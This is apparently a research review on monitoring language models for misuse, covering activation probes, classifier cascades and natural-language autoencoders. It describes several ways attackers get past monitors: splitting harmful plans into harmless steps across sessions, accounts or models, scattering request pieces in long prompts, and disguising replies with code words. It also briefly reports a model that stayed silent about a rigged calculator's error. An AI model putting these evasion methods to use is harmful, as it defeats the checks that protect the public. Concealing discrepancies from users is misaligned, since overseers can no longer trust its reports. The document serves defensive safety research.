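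The researchers hid 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests. At a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent, which means refusing about 400 harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55 percent. At another setting, the slowest detections took about 25 harmful steps with the new monitor, compared with 37 for the ordinary one. The new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased.

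Similarity is only an indirect sign that requests belong to the same plan. Three questions about the contents of one room would probably end up in the same group, but the parts of a plan can concern different subjects. In two months of tests where people tried to get past the monitor, it sometimes placed steps of one attack in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, so the researchers let the monitor draw on several related groups at once.

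In 2024, Jones and colleagues showed that someone can misuse a capable model that refuses harmful requests by combining it with a weaker one that doesn't. The 2025 study by Brown and colleagues applied this idea to its biology questions, using the weaker model to divide each question and assemble the answers. GPT-5 contributed to a correct answer on 50.6 percent of the questions this way, compared with 1.3 percent for direct requests. If the steps went to models from several companies, even a perfect monitor at one company would have access to only part of the plan.

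### What a detector in the activations could add

None of these decomposition studies evaluates an activation detector, whether a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or a J-lens reading. The nearest evidence is a two-dimensional map of a small Llama model's activations, made by Brown and colleagues in 2025. Pieces of refused questions mostly lay close to ordinary questions, while prompts written to trick the model into answering lay closer to the refused questions. This suggests that the pieces resemble ordinary questions in the model's activations too. But a two-dimensional map leaves out most of the activation, and a probe might distinguish the pieces from ordinary questions along a direction the map doesn't show.

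Alfano and colleagues tested a probe on long security sessions, though these weren't built from individually harmless steps. At a threshold that flagged 5.4 percent of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7 percent for a large language model that read the text. In one session, a user asked the agent to list the systems in a supposedly routine clean-up and later told it to destroy the data on them. The probe flagged only the second request, which is enough to catch a plan that contains a harmful step.

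When every step is harmless, whether a detector can catch the plan depends on which text the model has read. If the steps are all in one conversation, the activation at the question about clocks could represent "this completes the code", and a token-level detector might have a direction for that. The detector also wouldn't have to reread the conversation, since the model has already read it. Unrelated requests in between wouldn't remove the information, though the model might use it less.

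When the third friend asks about clocks in a new conversation, the model's context contains nothing about candles or windows. As with the tenant and the stranger at flat 12, no detector that reads activations can distinguish this friend from an innocent player who types the same question.

Agents are a partial exception. If an agent opens a file left by an earlier session, some evidence of the earlier steps enters the new conversation. DecompBench's agents often had to work this way and still refused few subtasks. But a model can represent something without acting on it, so it would be worth running a probe on the tokens where the agents read these files.

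Otherwise, something outside the model has to connect the sessions. It could use probe scores, for instance in place of the text monitor's suspicion scores in the first step of the grouping method. Adding up probe scores helps only if each step of the plan raises the score at least slightly.

### A longer view, or evidence that comes late?

When a monitor that sees one step at a time misses a harmful plan, there are two possible explanations. The evidence may have been available early to a monitor that saw enough of the history, or it may not have existed until the plan was nearly complete.

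Both can be true in the escape room example. Suppose one player in 1,000 wants the code and asks all three questions, while other players ask each question with a probability of 10 percent, independently. After the question about candles, the chance that a player wants the code is about 1 percent. It rises to about 9 percent after the second question and 50 percent after the third. A monitor that sees only one question can't estimate a chance above about 1 percent, so it needs to see the earlier questions too. But even if a monitor sees every question, the evidence gives little reason to refuse a player before the third, and about half of the players refused at that point are innocent.

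The experiments give more support to the idea that a monitor needs to see a longer history. Memory across sessions raised the share of attacks caught from 45 to 75 percent in Isak and Dressman's test, and the 30 stored queries helped the larger Llama model considerably. Neither could have helped so much if the evidence had been absent until the end. However, both tests judged whole histories, so they don't show how early the evidence appeared.

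Pramod and colleagues' results don't settle whether a monitor can detect a harmful plan whose steps are each harmless. Their monitors mostly flagged too early, and on a small sample, the monitor that judged requests together already had an AUROC of 0.885 after eight messages, or about two requests. But many of those plans contained openly suspicious steps, and some of the early signal may have come from the plans' subject matter.

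Another test shows how much the monitors rely on what comes before any harm. They copied harmful conversations up to the agent's first harmful act and had the agent refuse there. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these copies, always because of something earlier. These flags had some basis, since the user was pursuing a harmful plan, but an honest user whose work begins with the same steps would presumably be flagged too.

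DecompBench's subtasks would make a better test of timing, because the guard models and human checks found so little wrong with them individually. Researchers could pair each task with a legitimate job that has the same steps except for the last one or two, then record a monitor's score after every step. If the scores for the two jobs differed early, that would favour giving the monitor a longer view of the task. If they differed only once the steps did, that would mean the evidence does come late. Researchers could run the same test on a probe read at the end of each request, provided all the steps stay in one conversation.

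## How do deployed classifiers give cheap detectors the context they lack?

Google runs activation probes in its public Gemini products, and OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse for its GPT-5.6 model in 2026. Such a probe can still score one token at a time. It gets context from the text the guarded model has already processed, from how engineers train the probe and pool its scores, and from a language model that checks the suspicious cases.

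### Reading replies together with requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used two, one for the user's prompt and one for the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two ways to evade this pair in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A user could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and tell the model to put them together. Or the user could have the model disguise its reply, sometimes so that only someone who had read the prompt would understand it.

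For example, a user might ask the publisher's chatbot to refer to the characters in the unreleased novel as vegetables. The reply "The carrot inherits the farm" then gives away the ending, but a classifier that reads only the reply can't tell that the carrot stands for a character.

The new "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and keeps it in context while reading the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic paid people to attack the old and new systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate fell by about half.

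This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read replies than the old system did, so the added context may not explain the whole improvement. Running the exchange classifier took 50% more compute than running the old system.

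### Training a token score on a label for the whole conversation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then trained a classifier that needs much less compute, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. It joins the activations from all layers at token $t$ into one vector $\psi_t$ and computes a score $z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The guarded model has also processed the prompt by the time it generates "carrot", so its activation there may already represent the character.

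Each training conversation has only one label, which is a problem because the probe has to score every token as it comes. Suppose two conversations with the publisher's chatbot start with the same ten questions about the novel's setting. One user then gets the chatbot to reveal the ending, and the other asks about bookshops. The shared opening is labeled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

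The researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of $M = 16$ tokens, so that one extreme token counts for less:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

They also gave more weight to errors at positions where the probe's score is high:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge M} w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{r \ge M} e^{\bar z_r/\tau}}.$$

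Here $y$ is the conversation's label, $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and $\tau$ (set to 1) controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

Suppose the harmful conversation has 100 windows in the opening that score −4 and 10 at the end that score +4. Judged against the label, the opening scores are badly wrong, and with equal weights the average penalty would be about 3.7. The new weights give the entire opening only 0.3 percent of the total weight, which reduces the penalty to about 0.03. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the ending a high score.

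In a harmless conversation, the same weights heavily penalize a single high-scoring window. If one window scores +4 and the other 109 score −4, that window gets 96 percent of the weight, and the penalty is about 3.9. This suits a monitor that stops a reply at the first flag, because a single false alarm would interrupt a harmless conversation. But it also concentrates training on a few high-scoring windows, which He and colleagues blamed for false alarms over technical terms.

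Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used for training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. The probe missed the most attacks when it was trained without either change. Each change helped on its own, and using both worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. About 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and more succeeded against every version with fewer layers.

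The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two language-model classifiers and nearly as many as the larger, which the researchers had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The cause could be the sensitivity to topic that Schwarz found in simpler probes by testing them on matched pairs.

### Prompts of a million tokens

Training can teach a probe which tokens to score highly, but the other tokens in a long prompt can still outweigh them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* studies this problem with prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts. Some of the test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with one request placed before, after or between large amounts of code. Training on prompts this long multiplied the cost by 22, because their activations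 don't fit in the training chips' memory.

A long prompt can still dilute a harmful request when a probe learns to give irrelevant tokens a low weight, because the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request has 60 percent of the total weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, but less than 2 percent in a prompt of 900,000.

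An earlier remedy came from Anthropic. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes to recognise prompts about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language-model classifier they tried. They did much better by keeping a moving average of the token scores $s_t$,

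$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}e_{t-1},$$

and taking its highest value. Its memory is very short. A single token that scores 1 among zeros raises it to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875.

The Gemini study adds two designs. MultiMax first puts each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_t$. It then scores the tokens with several directions $v_h$ and adds up the highest score for each:

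$$s = \sum_h \max_t\,(v_h \cdot y_t).$$

Nothing in this formula shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The researchers chose the other design for further experiments. It takes a weighted average over every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
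| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Best window of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Learned weights, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

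Taking the maximum token score avoids the dilution, but longer harmless prompts have more chances to cross the threshold. If each harmless token independently has a one in ten million chance of crossing it, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 percent for a 10,000-token prompt and 9 percent for a 900,000-token prompt. Averaging scores over short windows removes many of these isolated spikes. This brought the errors on long prompts close to those of a probe trained on long prompts, without the extra computation.

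The multi-turn results are much less encouraging. These attacks begin innocently and become openly malicious over several turns, while the harmless conversations discuss computer security but never turn malicious. The training data included both kinds, yet the probe with the best window missed a quarter of the attacks. The moving average caught nearly all of them but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. (The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably had only 61 harmless conversations, and 3.3 and 11.5 percent would be 2 and 7 of them.) Pooling can preserve evidence in the token scores, but it can't add a connection between turns that the scores never picked up.

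The researchers acknowledge that they monitored only prompts, not replies, and that many of their results have wide error bars. They also don't expect their techniques to do much against attackers who adapt to the defence. When a language model rewrote harmful requests as part of a story, the chosen probe missed 42.5 percent of them, compared with 20.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

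Both companies therefore combine probes with language models in a cascade. A cheap detector screens everything, and a language model reads only what the detector flags. If screening costs $c_1$ per conversation, the language model costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of conversations reaches it, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this formula in 2025 and found that a cascade could cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

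The later Constitutional Classifiers show how much compute a probe saves. In Anthropic's first cascade, the screening model used a third as much compute as the main classifier and passed on about 10 percent of the traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, most of it from screening. In the final system, a probe that uses almost no compute does the screening and passes on 5.5 percent, so the total is about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of the earlier total, in line with the saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

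The system can tolerate many false alarms from the screening detector because it escalates flagged conversations instead of refusing them. Anthropic compares this to referring a request to a manager. A probe that is too sensitive to topic can therefore be useful if the topic is rare in overall traffic.

The language model can't catch harmful conversations that the probe doesn't forward. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, the probe forwards 95 percent of those, and the language model catches 98 percent of the harmful ones it reads. The system catches 931. A perfect language model would raise this only to 950, because it would never read the other 50. Those 50 may not be a random sample. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can make the weak detector score a prompt as confidently safe will never face the strong one. Slow escalation might have the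 same effect unintentionally. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, a probe tended to score a harmful reply as less harmful once the model had processed the earlier turns, so a cascade might fail to forward the conversations that need to be checked in context.

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A cascade can be more accurate than either of its detectors when the two make different mistakes. Anthropic's final system also uses this by scoring each escalated conversation with a nearly equal mixture of the probe's score and the language model's.

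The table compares Anthropic's four systems. Costs are relative to the oldest system.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

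Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with a rate of 0.38 percent from an earlier paper. But their own version of the old system refused 0.073 percent of queries, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Even if every refusal were a mistake, the final system would wrongly refuse only one query in 2,000.

The three systems that read whole exchanges had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old system, a result this favourable would happen about 4 or 5 percent of the time. This makes the case for reading exchanges stronger than the first comparison suggested. But the attackers' questions and rewards changed between rounds, which makes the counts harder to compare. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system, no attack got answers to all eight questions at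 half the unprotected model's level of detail. Experts outside the paid programme did this against the cascade of two language models.

All of this concerns a single conversation. If someone splits a plan between accounts, neither an exchange classifier nor a probe has access to the whole plan.

Computer security seems to force a harder trade-off. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company had tuned its safeguards conservatively and that they triggered a fallback in under 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05 percent of queries, since a session can include many queries and some fallbacks are justified. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the same general limits but allowed some searching for software vulnerabilities. A request with the same text can thus go from forbidden to permitted, and a probe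 trained on the old labels would need retraining or a new threshold.

### Detectors that answer in sentences

Probes and cascades produce a number, which can't represent how two facts relate. Researchers have also trained language models to turn activations into text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) describes a model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. In one demonstration, the model under study had learned a game in which it helped a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the goal of the game.

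*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, however, that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that text rather than on the model's own conclusions. Such an oracle would do well on many tests but add nothing to an ordinary text monitor.

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), the tools that the J-lens's developers used for comparison, don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

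$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The NLAs in the study recovered 60 to 80 percent of the activations' variance.

The descriptions can express relations that a list of words can't. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, as did a separate analysis of which SAE features influenced the answer. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

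But NLA descriptions also contain fabrications. One description of a text about Korean royal records included a historical source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that a claim was more reliable if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They could check only claims about the text, because there is no comparable way to verify claims about what the model was thinking.

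NLAs require too much compute for constant monitoring. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes roughly 27 trillion operations for a model with 27 billion parameters. That is about 70 million times as many as the all-layer probe needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, generate fewer descriptions by describing the average activation over a window of text. With 256-token windows, a 10,000-token transcript needs about 40 descriptions. The effect on accuracy depends on where the evidence is, as it does for the mean and the maximum. When a model invented a fact because its tools were broken, wider windows revealed the invention more often, until they extended beyond the invented passage.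 When a model was hiding a secret word, which showed up mostly at the start of its reply, each increase in window size reduced accuracy.

Bazzani and Mossing also had a language model briefly reward true claims and penalise false ones at the end of training, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

A stricter test is whether a description helps someone choose the true account of a conversation over a false one that differs in one or two details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) scores a monitor by how much of the gap between uninformed guessing and a perfect ranking it closes. If guessing would score 50 and a perfect ranking 100, a monitor that scores 56 has a gain of 12 percent.

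That was the gain for a language model judge that read NLA descriptions of a Qwen model's activations. For a Gemma model, the gain was about 25 percent. The same judge gained 92 to 100 percent from reading the transcripts themselves, 19 percent from an activation oracle's answers, and at most 7 percent from logit lens words. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. This fits how NLAs are trained, since a description that captures the subject can be enough to rebuild much of the activation even if it misstates who did what to whom.

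A monitor can read the transcript to learn any fact that the transcript establishes. Denamganaï therefore also tested a fact that it doesn't establish: whether the model chose its answer to an exam-style question because the prompt had hinted at it. The label came from running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little information about its influence.

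Bazzani and Mossing had trouble with a similar task on another Qwen model. Neither longer training nor more input from other layers and positions helped. They suspect the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe suggests that, at least in the two models it was trained on, the activations did contain this information, but it was lost when put into words.
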